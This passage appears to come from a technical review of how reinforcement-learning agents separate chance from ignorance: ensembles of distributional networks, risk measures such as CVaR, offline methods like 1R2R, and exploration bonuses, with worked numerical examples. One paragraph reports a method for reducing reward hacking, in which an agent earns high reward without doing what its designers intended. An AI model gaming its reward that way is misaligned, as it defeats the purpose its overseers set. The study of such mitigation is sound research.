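The ensemble can pass uncertainty back over many steps, because each network learns from its own predictions of later values. If the networks' estimates for a later state differ, their estimates for the actions that lead there will differ too. But the networks all train on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights and the resulting targets. In Sobel's example, networks that fitted the same five gambles perfectly would all estimate a success probability of 0.2 and a value of 10/3. The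 spread of their estimates would be zero, although the correct value uncertainty is 3.5. A statistical bootstrap addresses this by giving each network a different random sample of the data.

### Two networks with quantile outputs

Clements and colleagues tried to derive both estimates from a single framework. They start from QR-DQN, a deep Q-learning agent that outputs a list of quantiles of the return. Let yᵢ(θ) be the i-th quantile predicted by a network with weights θ. They treat the weights as uncertain and define

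σ²_epistemic = Eᵢ[Var_θ(yᵢ(θ))],

σ²_aleatoric = Varᵢ(E_θ[yᵢ(θ)]).

The epistemic term is the variance of each quantile across possible networks, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric term is the variance of the quantiles after each has been averaged over the networks. The two terms add up to the total variance over both networks and quantiles.

Calculating these averages exactly would take many networks, so Clements and colleagues use two, with weights θ_A and θ_B drawn approximately from the posterior:

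epistemic estimate = ½ Eᵢ[(yᵢ(θ_A) − yᵢ(θ_B))²],

aleatoric estimate = Covᵢ(yᵢ(θ_A), yᵢ(θ_B)).

Both estimates are unbiased if the two draws are independent. The squared difference between two independent draws averages twice their variance, which explains the factor of ½. In the covariance, the two networks' deviations from the average network average to zero, leaving the variance of the averaged quantiles.

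A third network estimates each action's mean return. The agent subtracts λ times the aleatoric standard deviation from this mean, then adds random noise whose variance is proportional to the epistemic estimate. It takes the action with the highest result.

### The windy cliff

Clements and colleagues tested this agent in a grid of two rows and five columns, where it had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The agent lost 1 point for each step and gained 10 for reaching the goal. On the ledge, wind had a 5% probability of knocking the agent off, after which the environment restarted. The risky path along the ledge had an expected return of 4.8, while the safe path always returned 4.

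With λ at 0.5, an agent with accurate estimates would prefer the safe path if the standard deviation of the risky path's return were above 1.6, since half of that would cancel the difference of 0.8. The researchers compared four agents, each with 30 random seeds:

| Agent | Path learned | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN with occasional random actions | Risky | Most |
| Two-network method without a risk penalty | Risky | Fewer than QR-DQN |
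| Risk penalty from the variance of one network's quantiles | Safe | More than with the covariance |
| Risk penalty from the covariance of two networks | Safe | Fewest |

The third and fourth agents differed only in how they estimated aleatoric uncertainty. When data are scarce, errors in individual quantiles can increase the spread of a single network's list of quantiles. Clements and colleagues proved that, on average, the variance of this list exceeds their aleatoric term unless the possible networks differ only by an equal shift in all the quantiles. They attribute the extra falls to this overestimate, which delayed the agent's discovery of the safe path. The delay probably occurred because the agent also penalized safe actions whose returns it had not yet learned to predict.

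They also tested the method without a risk penalty on five simplified Atari games, where it outperformed QR-DQN and two other agents. Even at the end of training, about 10–20% of its actions did not have the highest estimated mean. These results support using disagreement to guide exploration, but only the cliff experiment tested both estimates together.

### What the quantile estimates measure

Suppose there are only two equally likely networks. One predicts quantiles of −1 and +1, and the other predicts −3 and +3. Both give an expected return of 0, so there is no uncertainty about the value. But each quantile has a variance of 1 across the networks, so the method's epistemic term is 1. The averaged quantiles are −2 and +2, so the aleatoric term is 4.

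The first network estimates a return variance of 1 and the second estimates 9. Conditioning on the network gives an average return variance of 5 and a value uncertainty of 0. Clements and colleagues also use the law of total variance, but condition on the quantile's position in the list instead of on the network. Both calculations give the same total, but divide it differently between return variance and value uncertainty.

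The table compares the two divisions in this example and three others. The coin calculations assume an exact posterior and a very large number of quantiles.

| Case | Average return variance | Clements's aleatoric term | Value uncertainty | Clements's epistemic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles (−1, +1) or (−3, +3) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Quantiles (−1, +1) or (+1, +3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin of unknown bias, before any toss | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
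| Coin of unknown bias, after 10 heads and 10 tails | 0.239 | 0.191 | 0.011 | 0.059 |

The two divisions agree in the second row because one network's quantiles are the other's shifted by 2. Before the coin is tossed, the two divisions give the same two numbers with the labels reversed. If the probability of heads is p, the lowest 1 − p of the quantiles are 0 and the rest are 1. When every bias is equally likely, averaging each quantile across the biases gives values spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their variance is 1/12, or 0.083, which counts as aleatoric, and the remaining 0.167 of the total counts as epistemic.

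Clements's epistemic term measures uncertainty about the whole return distribution, including its shape. An agent that judges actions by their worst outcomes may need to know whether the lower quantile is −1 or −3. But an agent that maximizes expected return could waste time exploring an action whose average return it already knows. The epistemic term is never smaller than the value uncertainty under the same posterior, so using it can lead such an agent to explore or ask for help unnecessarily.

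The variance of one network's quantiles is a biased estimate of Clements's aleatoric term but an unbiased estimate of the average return variance if the network is drawn from the posterior. The cliff experiment shows that the covariance gave a better penalty during learning in this grid, but not that it was a better estimate of the average return variance.

Clements and colleagues prove that two networks give precise estimates as the number of quantiles grows, provided that errors in different quantiles are uncorrelated. But uncorrelated errors mostly cancel in the mean, so with 50 quantiles the value uncertainty would be only one fiftieth of the epistemic term. If both networks instead overestimate all the quantiles, they can differ little even when their estimate of the expected return is badly wrong. In a small regression test, networks with 10 units per layer had strongly correlated outputs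 and gave poor uncertainty estimates, while networks with 100 units per layer did better.

### Bootstrapped targets and later steps

The theory behind the two estimates assumes the networks learn from samples of the actual return, but in the reinforcement-learning version, both auxiliary networks learn from QR-DQN's bootstrapped targets. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that the epistemic term then measures "one-step" uncertainty about the target, not uncertainty about the full return. They argue that this measure still helps exploration because it identifies actions the agent has rarely tried.

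One-step uncertainty is less suitable for deciding when to ask for help. The two networks can agree closely on the target even if the estimated value of the next state is badly wrong, as in the earlier example of an action whose target was always 9. The agent would receive no warning until it reached the next state.

Valdettaro and Faisal found a related failure when they adapted an earlier medical method that used an ensemble of distributional networks. They trained it to evaluate a fixed policy on datasets of different sizes. By the end of training, its epistemic uncertainty was small for every dataset, even one with 25 observed transitions from an environment that has 80. The uncertainty followed the training loss and did not depend on the amount of data.

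Kanazawa and colleagues extended the quantile approach to continuous actions, such as motor commands. They train several critics, measure their disagreement about each quantile, and choose exploratory actions that increase this disagreement. All the critics learn from the same averaged target, so their disagreement also reflects one-step uncertainty. In a simulated one-legged robot, the average return was 1,111 with the original algorithm and 1,675 with the new method. Training the policy on only the lowest third of the quantiles raised it slightly, to 1,742.

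In a simulated power grid with changing loads, the method learned faster than the original algorithm but finished with a lower average return. After 4,800 steps, its average return was −48.3, compared with −122.8 for the original. After 15,000 steps, its average was −45.8, compared with −27.1 for the original. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that exploration based on epistemic uncertainty may be harder in a random environment, even though separating the two uncertainties should be most useful there.

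Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan (2023) note in *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that several other methods derive both kinds of risk measure from ensembles of distributional models. These include SENTINEL (Eriksson et al., 2022) and ensemble quantile networks for automated driving. Whether the disagreement within an ensemble includes uncertainty about later steps depends partly on whether each member learns from its own target or all members share one.

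Zanger and colleagues use a shared target but add a separate recursion for later ignorance. They measure the distance between two return distributions by the average gap between matching quantiles, known as the 1-Wasserstein distance. If b(s, a) is a bound on the total error and w(s, a) is the one-step error, then

b(s, a) = w(s, a) + cγE[b(S′, A′)],

where c depends on how the method approximates distributions. In practice, the agent uses ensemble disagreement in place of w and learns b as it would learn an ordinary value, treating the disagreement as a reward. It then adds a multiple of b to each action's expected return. Uncertainty about a later state can then influence the choice of whether to go there.

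The ensemble combines networks that output quantiles with networks that output probabilities at fixed return levels. The two formats lead to different predictions where data are scarce, so the members' predictions can still differ in unfamiliar states even when the ensemble is small. The method used four distributional models, while the information-directed agent it was compared with used 20 ordinary networks and one distributional network. In DeepSea grids of up to 100 by 100, Zanger and colleagues roughly halved the median number of unrewarded episodes compared with the alternatives. Performance fell markedly when they used only one output format, or when they trained the models independently and used their disagreement without the recursion.

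The recursion does not turn the distance between distributions into value uncertainty. For example, the distributions with quantiles (−1, +1) and (−3, +3) are 2 apart but have the same mean. Adding distances over many steps can also overstate the effect of independent errors, as adding standard deviations did in the earlier chain example. Zanger and colleagues need only an upper bound for exploration, but an agent that used the same bound to decide when to stop might stop too often. Some disagreement can also remain after training, because the two output formats approximate the same distribution differently.

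### Choosing which experience to replay

Many agents store past transitions and train on them repeatedly. Prioritized experience replay chooses transitions with large temporal-difference errors more often, on the assumption that the agent has more to learn from them. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that these errors may also be large because the reward or next state is random, in which case further training may help little.

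They add a third term to Clements's division. If Θ is the training target and m is the average prediction over all networks and quantiles, the average squared error is

(Θ − m)² + epistemic term + aleatoric term.

The first term matters because networks can agree and still be wrong. If all of them start with the same weights, for example, their disagreement is zero before they have learned anything. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues combine the first two terms into a "target epistemic uncertainty", E, and use A for the aleatoric term. The priority of a transition is then

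½ log(1 + E/A),

the same ratio of ignorance to noise that information-directed exploration uses.

In one illustration, five actions all had an average reward of 2, but the standard deviations of their rewards ranged from 0.1 to 2.1. Replay based on temporal-difference errors concentrated on the noisiest action. The proposed method chose the less noisy actions more often and learned the averages more accurately. It also outperformed a rule based only on how often the agent had replayed each action, because that rule does not account for the extra time needed to learn a noisy average.

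On 57 Atari games, an ensemble of ten distributional predictors achieved a higher median score with this rule than with ordinary prioritized replay. The ensemble was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the choice of transitions. Scores were much higher in Asterix and Chopper Command but somewhat lower in Breakout and Krull. Each result was an average of only three runs.

However, the target epistemic uncertainty does not disappear when learning is complete. The Atari version compares a random quantile of the prediction with a random quantile of the target. Even if the agent has learned the return distribution exactly, the average squared difference between the two quantiles is 2A, so subtracting A leaves a target epistemic uncertainty of A on average. Dividing by A keeps transitions from getting higher priority just because they are noisy, but E would be a misleading signal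 for asking for help.

A one-step measure is better suited to choosing which transitions to replay than to making an agent cautious, because training on a transition moves a prediction towards its current target and cannot directly correct an error in the later value that the target contains. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues therefore have less need to propagate epistemic uncertainty back from later steps, and their distance-to-target term does not do so.

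### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed four requirements for useful estimates. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as an agent trains in one environment, and it should be higher in a very different environment. An agent that chooses actions by sampling from the epistemic distribution should also learn faster, and perform better in new environments, than one that samples from the aleatoric distribution.

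They added four methods to DQN and tested them on balancing a pole, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a simulated spacecraft. The dropout and ensemble versions output a mean and a spread for each action, and use the variance of the means as epistemic uncertainty. Two networks that agree on the mean therefore give an epistemic uncertainty of zero, even if they disagree on the spread. The third method, deep kernel learning, applies a Gaussian process to features learned by a neural network, but it does not separate the two uncertainties.

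The fourth method, an evidential network, estimates how common a state's features were in the training data and converts this into a count of evidence. It then averages its prediction with a prior, giving the prediction more weight when the count is high. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore high in unfamiliar states. But the count covers only the present state, so the estimated uncertainty can be low in a familiar state that leads to an unfamiliar one. All four methods treat the bootstrapped target as an ordinary training label, and none adds a recursion to carry epistemic uncertainty back from later states.

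Only the evidential network's epistemic uncertainty fell during training. The other methods' estimates rose or did not stabilize, even though the agents were improving. The evidential network and deep kernel learning were also much better at recognizing states made of random noise. For all three methods that separate the two kinds of uncertainty, sampling from the epistemic distribution led to faster learning and higher rewards than sampling from the aleatoric distribution.

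These tests support keeping the estimates separate, but they do not compare either estimate with a known return variance or an exact posterior over values. A method could meet all four requirements and still produce variance estimates far too large or too small. Charpentier and colleagues also tested environments with altered observations, actions or transitions. Altered actions were the hardest case, and none of the methods offers a guarantee there. An agent might therefore detect unfamiliar observations but miss a fault in its own controls.

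## The case for a single combined measure

An agent that must make one irreversible choice, and cannot learn or ask anything first, may not need two separate variances. If it plays the ten-or-nothing gamble once, it assigns equal probability to returns of 9 and 0, whether it knows that p is close to 1/2, considers every p equally likely, or believes that p is either 0 or 1.

### Expected utility

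Expected-utility theory turns this example into a general argument. It assumes that the agent assigns a utility U(g) to every return g and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Averaging first within each possible environment M and then across environments gives

E[U(G)] = E[E[U(G) | M]] = Σ U(g) P(g),

where P(g) is the overall probability of the return g, counting both chance and ignorance. The environments no longer appear in the last expression. Two actions with the same overall distribution of returns therefore have the same expected utility, even for a cautious agent. If U(g) is √g, for example, the gamble has an expected utility of 1.5 under all three beliefs, and the agent values it as highly as a certain return of 2.25.

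*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* bases its measure of uncertainty on this kind of choice. The decision-maker specifies a loss for each action and outcome, then finds the action with the lowest expected loss under its overall beliefs. That expected loss is the measure of uncertainty, and calculating it does not require separating chance from ignorance. The variance and CVaR of the return also depend only on its overall distribution.

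The argument assumes that the agent is cautious about the return. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are cautious only about the environment. Such an agent calculates the expected return in each possible environment, then applies a risk measure to those values. In the ten-or-nothing gamble, the worst 10% of returns average 0 under every belief. The worst 10% of values average 4.25 under Beta(500, 500), 0.45 under Beta(1, 1), and 0 if the agent believes p is either 0 or 1. This agent would pay more to play when it knows p, even for a single play. Many people would too, but a defender of expected utility would call the preference a mistake because, by the agent's own beliefs, knowing p does not improve its chance of winning.

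### One risk measure for a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning is close to the one-shot case, because the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data. The learned policy may choose actions that the dataset barely covers, because errors in the agent's model make them look good. Earlier risk-averse methods used one technique to prevent this and another to avoid random losses. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) used a single risk measure for both.

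The 1R2R algorithm trains an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward. To simulate a step, it draws candidate next states from the whole ensemble and favours those with low estimated values. If the risk measure is CVaR at 10%, the algorithm picks only from the worst tenth of the candidates. An actor-critic algorithm then learns from a mixture of these pessimistic simulations and the real data. The candidates' values can vary widely because the networks' predictions differ or because each network predicts a noisy outcome, and the agent learns to avoid both situations.

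Rigter and colleagues showed how the two sources combine in a simple case. Suppose each network's prediction has a standard deviation of σ_A, the networks' mean predictions have a standard deviation of σ_E, and the value rises or falls linearly with the next state, with slope K. The value of the next state then has variance

K²(σ_A² + σ_E²).

For a normal distribution, the worst 10% of outcomes average 1.75 standard deviations below the mean. If K is 1, σ_A is 3 and σ_E is 4, the penalty is 8.8. The penalty would be the same if σ_A were 4 and σ_E were 3.

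The tests of 1R2R used two tasks with random outcomes. In one, the agent had to exchange 100 units of currency before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuated. In the other, it chose doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varied. The table gives normalized scores. CODAC is an earlier risk-averse method that learns a distribution of returns. RAMBO is pessimistic about its learned model but does not penalize randomness in outcomes.

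| Method | Currency: worst 10% of runs | Currency: average | HIV: worst 10% of runs | HIV: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without the risk measure | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with one network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

In the currency task, 1R2R did nearly as well with one network, so most of the benefit came from avoiding chance. In the HIV task, RAMBO did nearly as well as 1R2R, so avoiding chance may have added little there. Neither result is strong evidence for avoiding both sources at once, but 1R2R was the only method in the table that did well on both tasks. The risk measure also helped on robot tasks with no randomness, where training often became unstable without it.

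The results were less consistent when the researchers added random forces to the robot simulations. On the four datasets recorded while an agent was still learning, 1R2R's score for the worst 10% of runs was the best or within a point of the best. On one dataset that mixed mediocre and expert behaviour, it scored 10.8, while a simpler method that stays close to the recorded actions scored 60.2. The researchers also tuned 1R2R by running it in the environment, which an agent restricted to a fixed dataset could not do. They suggest that future methods adjust the aversion to each source separately, since one of the two estimates may be poorly calibrated.

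### Ten plays of the same gamble

The one-shot argument does not extend to single-play variances when the agent plays repeatedly. Suppose it commits to k plays with the same unknown p and adds up the returns without further discounting. With k plays in place of n customers, multiplying the first section's formula for the average profit by k² gives

Var(total) = k × average return variance + k² × value uncertainty.

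The table applies this to ten plays of the ten-or-nothing gamble.

| Belief about p | Variance of one play | Variance of ten plays | Probability of losing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(500, 500) | 20.25 | 204 | 0.1% |
| Beta(5, 5) | 20.25 | 368 | 1.1% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 20.25 | 810 | 9.1% |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 20.25 | 2,025 | 50% |

The expected total is 45 in every row. Under Beta(500, 500), the total has a standard deviation of 14, because good and bad luck mostly cancel across plays. If p is either 0 or 1, the total is either 0 or 90 and its standard deviation is 45, because the agent's error about p affects every play in the same direction.

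For a Beta belief with a total count of n, the second term of the formula is k/n times the first, so ignorance contributes more than chance once the number of plays, k, exceeds n. With Beta(5, 5) and ten plays, each term contributes 184.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) makes the same point with two agents that both assign a 1/3 probability to tails. One believes the coin has a fixed 1/3 chance of tails on each toss, and the other believes the coin always lands the same way. The first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1 in 3. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found clear differences between trained agents once it scored ten predictions jointly.

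An agent that maximizes expected utility can still use one overall distribution, but it must be the distribution of the ten-play total. The single-play distribution is the same in every row, so the agent cannot work out the total's distribution from it alone.

1R2R has this problem when a run repeatedly depends on the same unknown, because it makes a new draw from the whole ensemble at each simulated step. In the ten-or-nothing gamble, this would make every play an independent fair toss, with a ten-play variance of 202.5 under every belief. Benyamine and colleagues call unknown transition probabilities "static" if they are fixed and "resampled" if they are redrawn at each step. In their example, an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step until a process ends, and considers every probability of continuing equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return is 2.56 if that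 probability is fixed and 1.82 if it is redrawn. Treating a fixed probability as redrawn therefore makes even the expected return wrong, as it does in Sobel's gamble.

1R2R may partly compensate by applying its risk measure at every step instead of once to the total return, but this can make an agent far too cautious. If an agent tosses a coin known to be fair ten times, and each toss pays 9 or 0, the worst 10% of totals average 21. Applying CVaR at 10% to every toss gives a total of 0, as if the agent would lose all ten. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that risk measures of this kind can be overly conservative and are hard to interpret.

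### Caution about the whole return

An agent can avoid both problems by applying the risk measure once, to the total return, and updating its beliefs during the run. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) had already developed such a method. Its state includes the history of observations, so the transition probabilities change as the agent learns. After losing one bet, for example, the agent considers another loss more likely. The resulting distribution of total returns reflects chance, the agent's initial ignorance, and what it will learn during the run.

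They then maximize the CVaR of the total return, which is equivalent to maximizing the expected return against an adversary that can make bad environments, bad luck within an environment, or both more likely. For CVaR at level α, the adversary can multiply the probability of any combination of environment and course of events by at most 1/α. At 5% the limit is 20, so the adversary could make a bad environment four times as likely and a run of bad luck within it five times as likely.

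In the paper's betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The probability of winning has a Beta(10/11, 1/11) distribution, so it averages 10/11 but is sometimes close to zero. An agent that uses only the average would put the probability of losing six bets in a row at about 1 in 1.8 million. Under the full distribution, it is 1.9%, because one loss is strong evidence that the game is unfavourable.

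Rigter and colleagues evaluated several methods across 2,000 runs. All the methods in the figures below maximized the average of the worst 3% of runs, except the last, which maximized the overall average.

| Method | Average of the worst 3% | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate search with updated beliefs | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Planning with average probabilities | 0.00 | 15.72 |
| Search that ignores risk | 0.00 | 59.36 |

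The first agent avoided ruin by risking almost no money, but it gave up most of the possible winnings. Planning with average probabilities failed because it underestimated the chance of repeated losses. At a less cautious level, the worst 20%, planning with average probabilities achieved 19.33, close to the full method's 20.09.

In a second test, a car had to reach its destination over four types of road with unknown travel times. The cautious search raised the average of the worst 3% of runs from 5.56 to 23.51, while the overall average fell from 50.16 to 29.56. The cautious search took about 256 seconds of computation per run, compared with 74 for the search that ignored risk. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of a run, so the method does not scale well.

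*RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) also covers both sources of uncertainty, but uses risk measures related to exponential utility. These measures allow a simpler calculation that finds the best policy step by step, provided that the degree of caution changes over time. Some of the paper's objectives reduce to risk-averse planning with the average transition probabilities, which can underestimate repeated losses if the true probabilities are unknown but stay the same over time.

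### Combining, layering or dropping the penalty

Many offline methods unintentionally combine the two sources of uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that the variance of an ensemble's predictions includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Earlier work had described penalties on this variance as addressing one, the other, or both. The 2025 paper argues for learning without an explicit penalty. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) likewise argues that pessimistic objectives such as CVaR limit how well Bayesian agents can adapt.

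Other methods also make the agent cautious, but apply that caution differently. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) applies a risk measure to the whole return, and warns that errors in a learned model, such as the one 1R2R uses, can compound over many steps. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) uses one function to penalize randomness within each environment and a separate risk measure across environments. This lets a designer make an agent very cautious about uncertainty in its model but indifferent to randomness within an environment, which a single combined measure does not allow.

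Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines two sources of uncertainty to reduce reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. The method gives less weight to rewards where value estimates from an ensemble of networks disagree or where human annotators disagree about the reward. In tests with simulated annotators, it reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. It assumes that rewards are more likely to be wrong where there is more disagreement, so it would miss an error shared by all the networks and annotators.

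### Whether the split is a fact about the world

A deeper objection to separating the variances is that the same unknown can count as noise in one model and ignorance in another, as the differences between catalog customers can. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) trained agents on families of games with many levels. The same state can have different values in different levels, and the agent does not know which level it is in. Jiang and colleagues treat this uncertainty as aleatoric and represent it with a return distribution. In the betting game, by contrast, not knowing which version one is playing counts as epistemic uncertainty.

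Whether uncertainty about a sealed machine's payout counts as variance of returns or as uncertainty about expected value depends on the agent's situation, even if the machines stay the same. Suppose that half of all machines always pay 9 and the others never pay. If the agent gets a new machine for every play, experience won't help it predict the next result. The total payout from ten plays then has a variance of 202.5, compared with 2,025 if the agent keeps the same machine. If the agent could read the machines' serial numbers, it could also learn in advance which ones pay.

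Rigter and colleagues' example of an automated taxi service raises the same issue over time. Each morning the system does not know the traffic conditions, but it can learn them during the day, so its uncertainty about them counts as epistemic. For a forecast of the year's earnings, the same day-to-day variation in traffic would be mostly noise.

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about a coin toss, which someone who knew the coin's exact physical state might be able to predict. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes noise that is irreducible only within a chosen model from randomness in the underlying physical theory, but notes that both behave the same way when one splits the total uncertainty.

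The two parts can also be hard to separate in practice. In *Position*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) trained five networks to classify photographs of animals and vehicles, then mixed in pictures of house numbers. The estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty rose together, and the epistemic estimates were not consistently higher for the unfamiliar pictures. Adding the two estimates would not have solved this problem, because many familiar pictures also had high total uncertainty, and the total can be low when all the networks are confidently wrong. Aldomà and colleagues propose also modelling how likely each input is to belong to the kind of data the networks were trained on.

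The split depends on a model, but it is not arbitrary. *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) accepts that a single predictive distribution mixes the two sources and can cause confusion, but argues that an analyst can still distinguish them. To make the split precise, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* requires specifying the loss, how the agent learns from data, and how it will collect more data. The reducible part is then the expected fall in uncertainty after unlimited new data, and the irreducible part is what remains.

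With squared error as the loss, the agent's opportunities to learn determine how much of the sealed machine's variance of 20.25 is reducible. All of it is reducible if the agent can play the same machine again, but none is if every play uses a new, unmarked machine.

No agent has unlimited data, so the paper recommends estimating how much a limited number of new observations would reduce the uncertainty. For the ten-or-nothing gamble under Beta(1, 1), the agent expects the variance of a later play to fall by 6.75 after unlimited plays and by only 2.25 after a single play. If the agent instead knows that p is either 0 or 1, a single play removes the full variance of 20.25.

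## What the spread of a learned return distribution tells an agent

A distributional agent predicts a distribution of returns for each action, so it can calculate the variance with almost no extra computation. Some researchers have used the predicted spread as a sign of the agent's ignorance, to decide what it should explore, while others have treated it as real risk, to decide what it should avoid. Both uses can lead to poor decisions because the spread depends on the training process as well as the environment.

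### How the spread changes during training

QR-DQN learns its quantiles by quantile regression. Let τ be a quantile's level, for example 0.1 for the 10% quantile, and let α be the learning rate. In the simplest version, the estimate rises by ατ if a sampled return is above it and falls by α(1 − τ) if the return is below it. These steps balance on average when a fraction τ of the returns lie below the estimate.

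Suppose every return is exactly 0, and the estimates of the 10% and 90% quantiles start at −8 and 8. With a learning rate α of 0.1, each estimate moves by 0.01 per update and needs 800 updates to reach 0. Until then, the predicted spread is entirely due to incomplete training. If the returns are random instead, the predicted spread reflects both chance and incomplete training until it settles at the true spread. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, Mavrin and colleagues use the same two cases to show that a partly trained distribution contains some information about the agent's ignorance. But how fast the spread shrinks depends on the learning rate and starting estimates as well as on how much the agent has seen.

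In *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2018) based exploration on the predicted spread of returns alone, without the dropout of their earlier method. They again kept to deterministic environments, where returns vary only because the agent's choices vary. The agent chose the action with either the highest sampled return, using one sample per action, or the highest mean plus about two standard deviations.

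They tested this on the same kind of chain as before, where only one sequence of choices gives a reward. With 100 states, an agent choosing at random would find that sequence about once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. An agent that took occasional random actions learned nothing on the longer chains, but agents that used normal or categorical return distributions consistently solved even the longest one.

Moerland and colleagues attribute the result to differences in the training targets. When an action ends the episode, the target is a narrow distribution around 0, so the predicted spread for that action shrinks quickly. The targets for an action that continues along the chain include the still-wide predictions for later states, so the agent favours paths it has not finished exploring. They distinguish this spread from uncertainty about the mean, which depends on how often the agent has visited a state,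 and leave random environments to future work.

The practical algorithm in *Exploration by Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Agrawal, 2018) gives every return distribution the same fixed standard deviation, σ, so despite the paper's title, the predicted spread does not guide exploration. Instead, the agent maintains a probability distribution over the network's weights, draws one set of weights from it, and takes the action with the highest mean return under those weights. In a problem with a single state, this is exact posterior sampling. The uncertainty that drives exploration shrinks with experience, whereas σ does not. The method therefore supports exploring with value uncertainty rather than with the spread of returns.

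### A bonus that fades with time

Mavrin and colleagues used the predicted spread, but first showed how it can fail. In their test, an agent chose among ten actions whose average rewards came from a standard normal distribution. The best action's rewards had a standard deviation of 1, and the others had a standard deviation of 5. An agent that added a multiple of the predicted standard deviation to each mean kept choosing inferior actions, because their bonuses stayed about five times as large as the best action's, however much the agent learned.

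Their remedy was to shrink the bonus over time:

bonus = c √(log t / t) × predicted standard deviation,

where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant. The multiplier falls at the rate at which errors in estimated quantiles usually shrink. With this change, the agent did much better on the same test.

But the multiplier is the same for every action, whether the agent has tried it once or half a million times. UCB instead divides by the number of times the agent has tried each action. Mavrin's schedule makes the agent rely less on the spread over time, but it does not separate the part due to ignorance from the part due to chance. In the Atari experiments, where c was 50, the multiplier fell from about 4.2 after 1,000 steps to 0.19 after a million and 0.06 after ten million, when training ended.

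The learned distributions were often skewed, so Mavrin and colleagues measured only the spread above the median. This worked better than the full variance in a test with skewed rewards. The result is surprising because the best action's long tail pointed downwards and the others' pointed upwards, so ignoring the spread below the median gave the best action a relatively smaller bonus.

Across 49 Atari games, the agent collected on average 483% more reward during training than a QR-DQN agent that explored by occasionally taking random actions. It also did better in 12 of 14 games that are hard to explore. The average includes a very large gain in Venture, where performance dropped sharply if the multiplier stayed constant. These 2019 results show that the spread can help an agent explore early in training, but the baseline was a weak exploration method, not a direct estimate of value uncertainty.

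*Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later improved on this agent in three games by estimating the quantiles, and so the variance, more accurately. This improvement does not show that the spread measured the agent's uncertainty about expected value. More accurate quantiles also give better estimates of the mean, and the spread of a perfectly accurate return distribution would include none of that uncertainty.

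### Limiting overestimation

The predicted spread can also help correct a bias in Q-learning. When an agent bootstraps from the highest of several uncertain estimates, it tends to pick one that is too high. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, calculated a lower bound on this bias for a state that leads to a choice among k equally good actions. If the agent has tried each action N times and the rewards have standard deviation σ, the overestimate is at least

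γσ √(log k) / √(N π log 2).

With ten actions, a σ of 5, 25 tries of each action and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent overestimates the value by at least 0.93 on average.

Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates, one to choose the next action and the other to evaluate it. But it can underestimate values instead. ADDQ mixes Q-learning and double Q-learning updates, giving more weight to double Q-learning when an action's predicted variance is large compared with that of the other actions in the same state.

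Return variance is a reasonable guide here, because noisy rewards make estimates less accurate. But the overestimate also shrinks as N grows, while the predicted variance does not. Döring and colleagues showed that, in their example, the variance of the learned distribution averages σ² for every N, and only its scatter around σ² decreases. If σ is 5, the predicted variance averages 25 whether there are 10 samples or 1,000, but its standard deviation is 11.8 with 10 samples and 1.1 with 1,000. An agent can therefore use the predicted variance to tell which of two equally explored actions is noisier, but not whether it has tried either enough.

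Döring and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They prove that the values still converge in finite problems, so poor weights from a misleading spread mainly affect how quickly the agent learns. A misleading spread has broadly the same limited effect in Dong and colleagues' method, which weights training examples by return variance.

### Persistent noise and false confidence

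In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) argue that a return distribution should not be used in place of a posterior. More tosses of a fair coin narrow the posterior for the probability of heads, but the learned distribution of outcomes keeps half its weight on heads and half on tails.

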